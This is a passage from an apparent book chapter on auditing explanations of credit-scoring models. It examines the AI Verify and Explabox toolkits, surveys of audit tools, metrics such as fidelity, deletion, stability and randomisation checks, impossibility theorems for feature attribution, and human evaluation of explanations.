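Audit platforms remove some of these choices from lenders, because everyone who uses the same platform picks from the same short list of methods. An audit platform is software that tests a model, collects answers about how an organisation manages it, and combines the test results and answers in a report. Singapore's AI Verify is easy to follow from start to finish because its code, manuals and a specimen report are all public. Two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched it in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation, which describes itself in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* as a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now publishes it.

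### What the company supplies

Suppose the lender from the earlier example wants an AI Verify report on its credit model. It installs the toolkit on its own computers. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, the software runs within the user's enterprise environment, so the lender does not have to send its model or its applicants' records to anyone.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* lists the files the lender needs. The main one is a serialized model, which is a model saved as a file that another program can load and run. The others contain a set of test cases, the actual outcomes of those cases (the "ground truth"), and a background set that represents the population. The test set can also serve as the other two if it is suitable. The toolkit accepts random forests, boosted trees and neural networks from common software libraries, so it can take a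 model made of several hundred decision trees.

The lender picks all of these files. No step in the guide checks that the uploaded model is the one that refused the applicant, or that the test cases represent the people who apply. A lender can also observe defaults only among the people it lent to, so its ground truth will normally leave out refused applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation.

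In *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the foundation calls its tests black-box because they run the model on inputs and check only the outputs. But anyone with the model file could also read its parameters, so the lender gives the toolkit more access than the tests use.

The lender can start the tests from a web page or from the command line. If it uses the command line, the lender zips the results folder and uploads it for the report. This is useful for a large model that runs on another machine, but the report can then contain results computed elsewhere, and the guide describes no check that they arrive unaltered.

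The foundation's *How It Works* recommends that the user first design the report page by page. The design then determines which tests and checks the software requires. Ready-made templates somewhat limit the user's freedom to design the report. According to a note in the sample report, only unmodified reports that follow the testing framework may be called an "AI Verify Report".

### The technical tests

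In a technical test, software runs the model and computes a result. AI Verify has technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability. Its explainability tests use SHAP, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects, all described earlier.

The AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox* page shows that the SHAP test has few settings. The user chooses a global or local explanation, a background dataset, and how many cases to take from the background and test data (the page gives 25 as an example for both). No setting controls how the software fills in missing inputs, which determined whether income's share was 0 or 0.25 in the two-flag example. The use of a background dataset suggests independent filling, but an auditor would have to read the source code to be sure.

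A reference population of 25 is small enough for the result to vary noticeably between draws. In the two-flag model, where half of all applicants live in a flagged postcode, independent filling gave the postcode a share of 0.5. If the software instead draws 25 background cases at random, the share depends on how many of them come from flagged postcodes. By a binomial calculation, it falls outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 in nearly a quarter of draws. A larger background sample would reduce the variation but take more computing time.

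In local mode, the test explains a random case from the data, so the lender cannot use the documented settings to get an explanation for the applicant on €28,000. The default global mode averages over everyone. The test returns the input names, the cases it used and their SHAP values. It does not score the quality of the explanation, for example with the measure of fit that Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for LIME.

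### The process checks

A process check is a review of whether documents show that an organisation follows a stated practice. AI Verify groups its process checks under eleven principles. For each check, the organisation answers yes, no or not applicable and can add a comment.

The number of checks depends on the version. The AI Verify Foundation's current *AI Verify Testing Framework* page, which describes the update of 29 May 2025, lists 106 checks, while the specimen report from June 2023 has 85.

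| Principle | Specimen report, June 2023 | Framework page, after the May 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 15 |
| Explainability | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 15 | 10 |
| Safety | 9 | 17 |
| Security | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 7 | 10 |
| Fairness | 10 | 6 |
| Data governance | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | 8 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 1 | 6 |
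| **Total** | **85** | **106** |

The update extended the framework to generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) and added many checks on safety and accountability but none on explainability. The manual for version 2.0 of the toolkit still refers to 85 criteria. The PDF edition of the updated framework, also called *AI Verify Testing Framework*, has 13 transparency items, while the web page has 15. A company that says it completed the AI Verify checks should therefore state which edition it used.

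Under the single explainability check, a company should prefer models that people can interpret and, if it chooses a less explainable one, document its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. It should also apply explanation techniques, such as "word clouds", as part of continuous improvement. The PDF also includes one technical test, for traditional models only, in which the company determines how much each input contributes. The required evidence is "values obtained from technical tools". Any values meet this requirement, because the framework sets no standard for their accuracy or stability.

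The framework acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain how a black-box model reached a particular decision, and suggests accountability and open communication as substitutes.

Transparency item 1.1.4 is closer to the refused applicant's problem because it covers whether the company tells people which factors led to a decision and whether an automated system made it. The evidence is correspondence, and the example given is a message telling a shopper that a product appears because of an earlier purchase. The lender could submit its refusal letter. An assessor following the item would confirm that the letter gives a reason, but would not need to run the model to check whether the reason is true.

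Some of the reproducibility checks may be more useful to a later auditor than any of the explainability checks. They cover logs of every input and output, and records of whether a human accepted the model's recommendation and which version of the model was in use when. The checks establish only that these records exist, but an auditor could use them to rerun the refused application on the right version of the model with a higher income and see whether the decision changes.

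### The specimen report

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample report on a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The company is fictional and the data are mock, so the figures are not evidence about any real lender, but they show what information a reader of such a report would have.

The summary page records that the software successfully ran three out of three technical tests, which means only that the tests finished. The foundation's 2023 leaflet, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, explains that AI Verify does not define ethical standards and so has no pass or fail. Of the 85 process checks, the company answered yes to 32, no to 29 and not applicable to 24.

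The explainability page has a bar chart of the eight inputs with the largest SHAP values. In order, they are loan amount, income, age, gender, race, home ownership, prior count and loan interest. For a credit model, gender in fourth place and race in fifth would be alarming, but the text beneath the chart does not comment on either. It recommends that the company consider sharing the factors with stakeholders or, if this would expose confidential information, grouping them into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive". A lender that followed this advice could fold gender and race into a category such as "personal details", and outsiders would not see how high either ranked.

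The bars show absolute values, so a reader cannot tell whether being a woman raised or lowered an applicant's estimated risk. The fairness test, a few pages later, covers gender but not race, because the company chooses which inputs to test. The company also chose the two error measures, on which the two genders differed by at most 0.04. The chart shows that race influenced the predictions, but the fairness test does not show whether the model makes more mistakes about some racial groups than others.

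The model was right about only 50 percent of the test cases, and 26 percent after the software altered the inputs to mislead it, but these figures appear only on the robustness page. The SHAP chart still looks sensible, as the charts did in Bordt and colleagues' experiment with random labels. A reader who saw only the explainability page would not know that the model hardly works.

The report also doesn't connect the checklist to the tests. The company answered no to the explainability check, so the report includes a general warning about the risks of choosing a less explainable model. But the file name shows that the model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does. An auditor could open the file and read the weight on gender, which would be quicker and more conclusive than interpreting the chart.

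### What the report supports

For the lender's disclosure claim, "we tell people that AI is used", the evidence in the report is the company's own statement that documents exist. In the specimen, the fictional company answered yes to telling people that it uses AI and no to telling them which factors led to a decision. These answers are useful if they are correct.

A report can weaken a claim about mechanism more than it can support one. If a lender says that race plays no part in its model but race appears in the SHAP chart, the claim is in doubt once the auditor has ruled out conditional filling, which can give a share to an input that the model ignores. An input's absence from the chart is much weaker evidence. A chart of the top eight inputs to the lender's model would leave out thirty-two others, and postcode could be one of them. Even a chart of all forty would not identify substitutes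 for postcode.

The report supports almost no claims about faithfulness. It does not score how well the SHAP values match the model in any of the senses distinguished earlier, and it does not compare those values with the reasons in the lender's letters. The report would look the same even if every letter named income while the model relied mainly on existing debts.

The report has no evidence from applicants, so it cannot show that they understand the explanations. The updated framework comes closest to addressing this in an item for generative AI, which suggests interviews, questionnaires or observation of users. These methods are suitable, but the item uses them to check whether users realise that they are dealing with an AI system and that it makes mistakes. The specimen recommends asking the people affected by the company's model whether they receive adequate information, but leaves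 this to the company.

### Explabox

The Dutch police use models that sort text, and their auditors had to assemble a separate tool for each part of an audit. *Explabox* (Robeer, Bron and colleagues, 2025) presents an open toolkit that covers the whole audit in four steps: explore the data, examine the model's performance, explain its predictions, and expose its weak points. Most of the developers work at the National Police Lab AI at Utrecht University, and the police supported the project, so when the police run the toolkit on their own models, they are conducting a first-party audit.

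Explabox accepts any model that a user can call as a Python function, which is a looser requirement than AI Verify's. In principle, an auditor could write a short function that sends texts to a model on somebody else's server and returns the answers. The auditor would then need only black-box access to the model and suitable data. Explabox's online documentation mentions models from outside suppliers as well as those built in-house.

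The toolkit offers more ways to explain single predictions than AI Verify does, including LIME, SHAP, short rules and counterfactuals. In a demonstration on medicine reviews, it explains the model's rating for the sentence "Hate this medicine so much!" with LIME unless the user asks for another method. The developers offer LIME with its default settings to make the toolkit easier to adopt, but the person running the audit may never think about LIME's distance setting, σ.

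Like AI Verify, Explabox produces explanations without testing them. Robeer and colleagues describe no measure of faithfulness, and a user who ran LIME and SHAP on the same text and got different top words would have to interpret the difference alone.

Explabox keeps better records. It controls the random seeds from one place and logs the data and settings behind each result, so a second auditor can repeat the analysis exactly. Hinns and colleagues asked providers to disclose this kind of information. However, the logs would not include earlier attempts made outside the toolkit.

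The expose step can test a mechanism claim without relying on an explanation. It can swap male pronouns for female ones in a text, run the model again and compare the outputs. If the police said that a model sorting crime reports did not use the victim's gender, one changed output would disprove the claim. AI Verify's fairness test compares error rates between groups, which would not test that claim, because a model could use gender and still have the same error rate for men and women.

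### Commercial platforms

Companies also sell software for this work, but outsiders can find out much less about it. Citrusx, for example, describes its own product in *The Citrusx Platform*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The company calls it an end-to-end platform for transparency and explainability and says that listed companies in regulated industries trust it. The customers are the organisations that run the models, and the product monitors those models continuously instead of producing a single report.

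The entry omits facts an auditor would need: whether Citrusx requires the model file or only the ability to send queries, which explanation methods it uses, and whether it ever checks an explanation against the model. No user has contributed a use case. The OECD states that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue.

IBM's AI Explainability 360 also comes from a company, but it is an open library that anyone can inspect. Unlike the other tools here, it offers "proxy explainability metrics" as well as a range of explanation methods, according to its entry in the same catalogue, *AI Explainability 360*. These metrics are scores computed in place of a direct judgement of how good an explanation is. A user can therefore at least try to test an explanation, although the result depends on how good the scores are.

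### What tools auditors have and what they lack

Like most audit tools, AI Verify and Explabox concentrate on measuring models and reporting the results. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023 and sorted them by the stage of an audit they support. They also interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools, from 24 organisations including technology companies, government agencies, universities, charities and news outlets.

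| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Access to models and data through the operator | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

These counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. The largest group consists mostly of documents, including 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments. Only 8 percent of the group includes any code or data. Both tools for communicating results visualise datasets. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports, so a journalist comparing audits of several lenders would have to find them one by one.

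The advocacy tools include a forum for people fighting algorithm-assisted cuts to public benefits and an app that helps gig workers avoid bad offers. Tools like these are designed from the point of view of people such as the refused applicant. AI Verify automatically generates a report, but the report's recommendations are for the company.

Ojewale and colleagues searched in English and acknowledge that most of the tools they found come from Western organisations. Their search ended before the recent growth in testing of generative AI, so the totals are now out of date, but a few missed tools would not explain the gap between 184 and 2.

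Thirty-three of the tools are for explainability, and 42 percent of those are proprietary, compared with 22 percent of all tools in the survey. An auditor who cannot inspect a tool's method cannot tell which assumptions produced an attribution. SHAP, which is open, was the most popular performance tool on GitHub. But Ojewale and colleagues cite research arguing that people easily misuse Shapley values, and one interviewee at a start-up was not convinced that some of the methods in such tools were valid at all. A government auditor shared Apley's concern about unrealistic combinations of inputs.

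Interviewees complained most often about access to data. Few tools give auditors controlled access to models, and most of those come from the companies under scrutiny or similar ones. For-profit firms developed 75 percent of them. A civil society auditor said that the people who get access are usually those willing to "say nice things" about the technology. One journalist preferred to work without a company's help, because the company controls what it shows auditors, while its system's outputs affect people whether or not it cooperates.

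### The same software in an outsider's hands

The foundation's leaflet describes AI Verify as suitable for "self or independent assessment", and the framework page lists external auditors among its users. The software produces the same kind of report in either case, so a reader has to find out who ran it. For the specimen, the company chose the model file, the data, the inputs to test for fairness and the answers to all 85 questions.

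An outside auditor could use the same toolkit differently. She could copy the model from the system that makes the lender's decisions, draw her own sample of applications, including refused ones, and use several thousand background cases instead of 25. She could test race as well as gender. For each "yes" in the checklist, she could ask for the document and compare it with what the lender did. For example, she could take a hundred refusal letters and rerun the model with the stated reason changed. The toolkit would save her some programming, but most of the audit's value as evidence would come from her choices and the lender's inability to overrule them.

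The UK government says in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* that who carries out assurance matters as much to the public as how it is done. It considers outside firms particularly important for independent verification, but accepts that developers and users of AI also check their own systems.

The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCS) has built a self-assessment toolkit, AIM, on top of AI Verify. It has a fairness test, a SHAP test and yes-or-no questions on eight principles. According to CCS's *Fact Sheet*, a business might discover with SHAP that its pricing model responds strongly to a competitor's actions, which could be a sign of collusion, or that it depends on customers' ages, which could mean it is exploiting vulnerable people. Businesses whose models the tests do not support can skip them and answer only the questions. CCS does not endorse businesses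 that finish the assessment, but it says that using the toolkit could count as a mitigating factor when it calculates a fine.

This seems a reasonable way to encourage companies to look for problems early. But it also rewards a company for a check that outsiders may not have reviewed, and a company whose AI system relies on customers' ages has the least reason to choose settings that would reveal it.

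Singapore has also begun to build a supply of outside testers. In a pilot from March to May 2025, the foundation paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. On 14 October 2026 it named the first five firms in an accreditation scheme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The foundation assesses firms' technical competence, track record, operations and finances. Under the rules of its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts twelve months and does not guarantee that a system is safe, and a firm's assessment does not cover changes the client makes afterwards.

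The scheme covers firms that test generative AI applications, so it would not help the lender find an accredited tester for its credit model's explanations. The foundation's newer work has also moved toward generative AI. At the same event, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a starter kit for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Chee reports that the kit examines both whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including the tools it used, the information it opened and the permissions it had. Much of that evidence comes from logs that the system records while the agent works, whereas a SHAP chart is calculated from the model afterwards.

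## How explanations are scored

AI Verify and Explabox produce explanations but don't score them, so an auditor needs other software to measure how well a SHAP chart describes the lender's model. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) presented Quantus, an open toolkit with 27 scores for explanations. By their count, IBM's AI Explainability 360 had two.

There is no known correct explanation to compare against, so explanations are scored by changing something, usually the model's input and sometimes the model itself, and checking whether the results fit the explanation. Each score therefore relies on an assumption about what a good explanation would predict. These assumptions differ enough that the same explanation can get the best possible result on one score and the worst on another.

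### Local fidelity

Local fidelity measures how well LIME's small linear model, *g*, fits the lender's model, *f*, around one application. A common version is a weighted R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

As before, the sums run over altered copies of the application, and closer copies count for more. Here *f̄* is the weighted average of the lender's estimates for all the copies. A score of 1 means the small model reproduces every estimate, and 0 means it does no better than giving every copy that average.

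Infidelity applies the same idea to any feature attribution. Shanklin and colleagues give the formula as

$$\mathrm{INFD}=E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where *I* is a random change to the application *x*, and φ is the attribution, which the formula treats as an effect per unit of each input. Suppose the explanation implies that the applicant's estimated risk falls by 0.5 percentage points for every extra €1,000 of income. For a raise of €6,000 it predicts a fall of 3 points. If the lender's model actually lowers its estimate from 14 to 9 percent, the fall is 5 points and the squared error is 4. The software averages this error over many random changes, and a lower average is better.

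Both scores depend on which changes the software tries. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so a provider can raise LIME's fidelity by shrinking the neighbourhood. The explanation may then be accurate for a €50 change in income but not for the €6,000 change the applicant has in mind.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) uses a wider test that treats each explanation as a rule. If the reasons for one person's decision also fit a second person, the second person should get the same decision. LIME's explanations had a false positive rate of 19.8 percent on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 15.7 percent on German Credit and 3.3 percent on a third loan dataset. These figures matter more to an auditor than how well an explanation matches the model near one application, because people who compare their refusal letters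 will apply the reasons in much the same way.

### Deletion and insertion

If income and debts really drove the refusal, then replacing them with harmless values should bring the applicant's estimate down. A deletion score measures how fast this happens. The software ranks the inputs by their attributions, replaces them one at a time from the top, and averages the model's estimates along the way:

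$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here *x*<sup>(k)</sup> is the application after the software has replaced the top *k* inputs. A low score is good because it means the estimate fell early.

Suppose one explanation of our applicant's refusal ranks her inputs as income, debts and years in the job, while another ranks them as years in the job, income and debts. The auditor replaces the values one at a time, in ranked order, with the average among accepted applicants. Under the first ranking, the estimate goes from 14 percent to 11, 7 and 6, so the deletion score is (14 + 11 + 7 + 6) / 4 = 9.5. Under the second, it goes from 14 to 13, 10 and 6, for a score of 10.75. The first explanation does better because a lower score is better.

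If the auditor instead replaces the values with zeros, a common default, an applicant with no income looks very risky and the order of the two explanations reverses.

| Ranking in the explanation | Replacement | Estimates (%) | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, years in job | Accepted average | 14, 11, 7, 6 | **9.5** |
| Years in job, income, debts | Accepted average | 14, 13, 10, 6 | 10.75 |
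| Income, debts, years in job | Zero | 14, 30, 22, 24 | 22.5 |
| Years in job, income, debts | Zero | 14, 16, 33, 24 | **21.75** |

The model and the explanations are the same in both halves of the table. The second half includes an applicant with no income, no debts and no time in a job. If the training data has nobody like that, the model's 24 percent is an extrapolation, and the score partly measures how the model extrapolates.

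These numbers are invented, but Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in real image classifiers. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing the deleted pixels with black, noise, local averages and several other fillings. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on which filling was used.

They also proved that this happens even with a scorecard, a simple model that adds up each input *x*<sub>i</sub> times its weight *w*<sub>i</sub>. Setting an input to zero lowers the total by *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>, so the best explanation ranks inputs by weight times value. Adding random noise to an input changes the total in proportion to *w*<sub>i</sub> alone, so the best explanation ranks inputs by weight. For an applicant with large debts and a small weight on each euro of debt, the two rankings can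 differ a lot, though both describe the scorecard correctly.

Insertion runs the test in reverse. The software starts with a blank input, restores the most important values first and measures how quickly the model's original output returns. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings changed much less across eleven fillings and 14,000 explanations. But about 80 percent of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still very unlike anything in the training data. They conclude that insertion favours methods that quickly make the image more like the training data, which has little to do with why the model classified the original photograph as it did.

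A good filling would remove information without producing strange inputs, but none of the existing fillings they tested did both well. They propose using the model itself to generate a filling, by searching for an image that leaves its last internal layer inactive. This improves the trade-off, but an auditor would need access to the model's internals.

Another way around the problem is to retrain the model on training data with those inputs deleted. But the auditor is then testing a new model rather than the one used to refuse the applicant.

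For refusal letters, there is at least a reason to prefer one replacement. The applicant wants to know why she was refused when others were accepted, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing her with somebody close to the approval line. One of the example methods in the official interpretation of the US rules also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a comparison, but their example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input, which would have been accepted easily.

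### Enough to refuse, or needed to refuse

Deletion has a second weakness when either of two inputs is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose the lender's model adds 6 points to the risk of anyone who has missed a payment or been bankrupt. An applicant with both has an estimated risk of 14 percent, and her letter mentions only the missed payment.

This letter does badly on one score that Shanklin and colleagues discuss and well on another. Comprehensiveness is how far the estimate drops when the stated reasons are removed, and a large drop is good. Removing the missed payment doesn't change the estimate, because the bankruptcy still triggers the 6 points, so the letter scores 0, as it would if the missed payment were irrelevant. Sufficiency is how far the estimate drops when only the stated reasons are kept, and a small drop is good. If the other inputs make no difference, the missed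 payment alone keeps the estimate at 14, so the letter again scores 0, which is a perfect score for sufficiency.

Both scores are working properly. The missed payment was enough to produce the extra 6 points but wasn't necessary for them. Shanklin and colleagues express eight published scores in a common form and find this kind of difference throughout. Some scores measure whether the attributions predict changes in the output, others whether disturbing the named inputs changes the output, and others whether keeping those inputs preserves it. Better measurement would not make these scores agree, so an auditor has to decide what the letter is supposed to mean before choosing one.

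### Stability

Two applicants who differ by a few euros should normally get similar reasons. A stability score puts a number on this by comparing the change in the explanation, *e*, with the change in the application:

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\;\frac{\|e(x')-e(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

If *L* is 2, the explanation for any application within distance *r* of the original differs from the original's explanation by at most twice the distance between the two applications. Suppose income gets an attribution of 5 points at €28,000 and 2 points at €28,500. The attribution changes by 3 points over €500, so *L* is at least 6 points per €1,000.

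An auditor can usually say only that the score is "at least" a certain value, because software cannot try every nearby application. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used 20 random variations per case to measure a closely related score, the largest change in the explanation. With 40 inputs, 20 variations could easily miss the one that changes the explanation most.

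Explanations can also easily be stable without being right. A lender that told every refused applicant "your income is too low" would have *L* = 0, a perfect score. Some instability is accurate. If the model's predicted risk jumps at an income of €30,000, applicants just below and just above that level are in different situations and should get different explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability reports should name both the explanation method and the model, since a result for one method may not hold for another.

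Randomness inside the explanation method can greatly inflate the instability score. Two runs of LIME can differ slightly even for identical applications, and dividing that difference by a tiny change in the application gives a huge ratio. This may partly explain why LIME and SHAP did badly in *OpenXAI*, a public benchmark for explanation methods (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022). On German Credit, the logarithm of instability was 9.6 for LIME, 10.0 for SHAP and 12.8 for explanations made of random numbers. It was −0.8 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes on the way from a reference input to the real one.

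### The randomisation check

The randomisation check changes the model and leaves the application alone. The auditor scrambles the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and explains the same decision again. If *f̃* is the scrambled model, the result is the similarity of the two explanations, for example their rank correlation:

$$\rho\bigl(e_f(x),\,e_{\tilde f}(x)\bigr)$$

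A value near 1 is a failure. The scrambled model retains nothing it learned about borrowers, so an explanation that survives the scrambling cannot depend on what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the check in 2018 for image classifiers, along with a variant that trains the model on random labels. According to Picard and colleagues, the check exposed methods that depended only on the image. The outlines these methods highlighted looked convincing because they traced the edges of the object in the photograph, but they would have done so for any model.

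A lender's explanation software could fail in the same way if it always listed the applicant's most unusual values. The list would look sensible and match her file, but it would stay the same if someone scrambled the model.

Passing the check proves very little, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass easily. A failure also needs careful interpretation, because the result depends on how the auditor scrambles the weights and compares the explanations. Hedström later led work on repairing the check, and Quantus now includes two modified versions, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. To run the check, an auditor needs white-box access, which lets her inspect the model's parameters and compute with them. The file that a company loads into AI Verify would be enough, but AI Verify has no such check.

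### Whether the scores agree

OpenXAI shows how much a benchmark's designers decide in advance. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on HELOC, a set of 9,871 home equity credit records with 23 inputs, and compared six explanation methods on 1,000 test cases. Because the model is simple, they could compare each explanation with a "ground truth". They also measured the prediction gap, which is how much the model's output changes when the software alters the inputs the explanation ranks highest.

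| Method | Rank correlation with ground truth | Share of top inputs in common | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.039 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.076 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.076 |

SHAP scored hardly better than random numbers at explaining the credit model, evidently because the ground truth was the model's weights. The gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input, scored perfectly, and for this type of model it ranks the inputs exactly by their weights. SHAP multiplies each weight by how far the person's value is from average, so it measures what made this person different from others. If the software disturbs inputs by adding noise, the prediction gap also favours ranking by weight, for the reason that Picard and colleagues proved. SHAP did worse on both measures because they share an assumption,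 so the second result adds little to the first.

OpenXAI also compares scores between groups, and a lender's auditor should do the same. On the census income data, SHAP was noticeably more faithful for one sex than the other by one of the scores, so a good average can hide worse explanations for women.

Larger comparisons give mixed results. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that tested 17 explanation methods with 20 scores in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting scores made the rankings unreliable. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods with 17 scores on models that read scanned documents. Their results were somewhat more positive, with several of the faithfulness scores agreeing moderately or strongly, but they judged two of the scores unreliable, including a version of infidelity.

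The most faithful method in that comparison was occlusion, which covers up part of the input and records how much the output changes. Deletion scores do nearly the same thing, which gave occlusion an advantage. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method directly on deletion and insertion scores. This is reasonable if the scores are sound, but a provider who knows which score the auditor will use can also train a method to do well on it.

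An explanation's score depends at least as much on the data as on the method. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness check in 6 percent of cases on Californian house prices, but on wine ratings SHAP failed in 26 percent and LIME in 20 percent. Pereira and colleagues scored LIME, SHAP and a simple deletion method on 32 tabular datasets and concluded that the quality of the explanations depended mainly on the complexity of the data and the distribution of its inputs. Whether the model had predicted a case correctly was a poor guide to the quality of the explanation. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about the lender's model from a vendor's faithfulness figure on a public dataset, and has to recompute the score on the lender's own applicants.

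Researchers have also evaluated the scores themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines diagnosticity as the probability that a score ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Calculating it requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, so researchers usually pair a real explanation with a random one, as Shanklin and colleagues describe. A score that fails this test is useless, but the test doesn't show whether a score can help an auditor choose between two plausible explanations.

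*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys, finds that researchers often introduce a score without stating which property it measures, and rarely acknowledge that it disagrees with other scores. Better reporting would help. Hedström and colleagues built warnings into Quantus because results can depend heavily on a score's settings, which they describe as well known in practice. Scores for explanations written by language models can also disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two of them disagreed on 48 percent of a set of commonsense questions.

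### What SHAP can fail to reveal

The scores above measure how good one explanation is. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what anyone could learn from an attribution even if the software computed it perfectly. Their answer covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one:

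$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-E\,[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if an input's attribution depends only on that input's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which is why people often recommend them.

A model with a single input shows the difficulty. Suppose two lenders' models use only income. Both estimate our applicant's risk at 14 percent when she earns €28,000, and both average 9 percent over the reference population. With one input, completeness fixes the attribution at 14 − 9 = 5 points, whatever else the model does. If she earned €34,000, the first model's estimate would fall to 11 percent. The second model's would rise to 17 percent, with lower estimates at other incomes keeping its average at 9. Both lenders can truthfully report that her income added 5 points to her estimated risk,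 but neither report would show whether a raise would lower or increase the estimate.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of inputs. The user sees the attribution for one input and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the applicant, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the chance of not accepting it when the first is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

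$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit without any explanation. The proof generalises the example of the two lenders. For any attribution and any behaviour close to the applicant, some model has both that attribution and that behaviour, because its behaviour further from the applicant can make up the difference.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some of the reference population outside the range in question. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough that behaviour inside the range doesn't restrict behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition, but linear models do not. The output of the lender's several hundred decision trees changes in steps rather than gradually, so the theorem as stated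 does not cover them, although the example of the two lenders works just as well with steps.

The result is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP usually misleads people. If the lender has built its model so that more income never raises the estimate, the user can rule out the second model in the example. For a very small change in one input, the gradient gives the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages and found that, in a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

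The researchers then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 cases per network. They tested whether the attributions showed which direction of change to an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. LIME and gradients could do better on the simpler tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

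Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's outcome. The theorem shows that this inference isn't safe. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. If the applicant asks whether €6,000 more would help, the lender can enter €34,000 and check the result.

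*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" seems to mean that the ranking covers every pair of inputs. In the earlier example, the income and postcode flags always agree in the lender's data, so one training run may produce a model that uses postcode and the next a model that uses income. A ranking that is faithful to both models must either change when the lender retrains or leave the two inputs unranked.

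### Testing explanations on people

None of these scores involves a person, and most research on explanations doesn't either. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability (0.7 percent) reported a study with people. The figure depends on which papers are counted, since a keyword search includes papers that merely mention explainability. A narrower survey of papers from 2014 to 2020, cited by Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, found that one in five evaluated explanations with users.

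*Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a 2025 review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers research on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films or products. It found five kinds of evaluation: case studies, comparisons with other systems, adjustments of the system's settings, surveys, and trials in operation. Researchers strongly favoured tests of correctness, which check whether a system works as its designers specified, over tests of effectiveness, which check whether it does what it should in the real world. For the lender, a deletion score would be a test of correctness, while a test of effectiveness would check whether refused applicants corrected more errors in their files after reading the letters.

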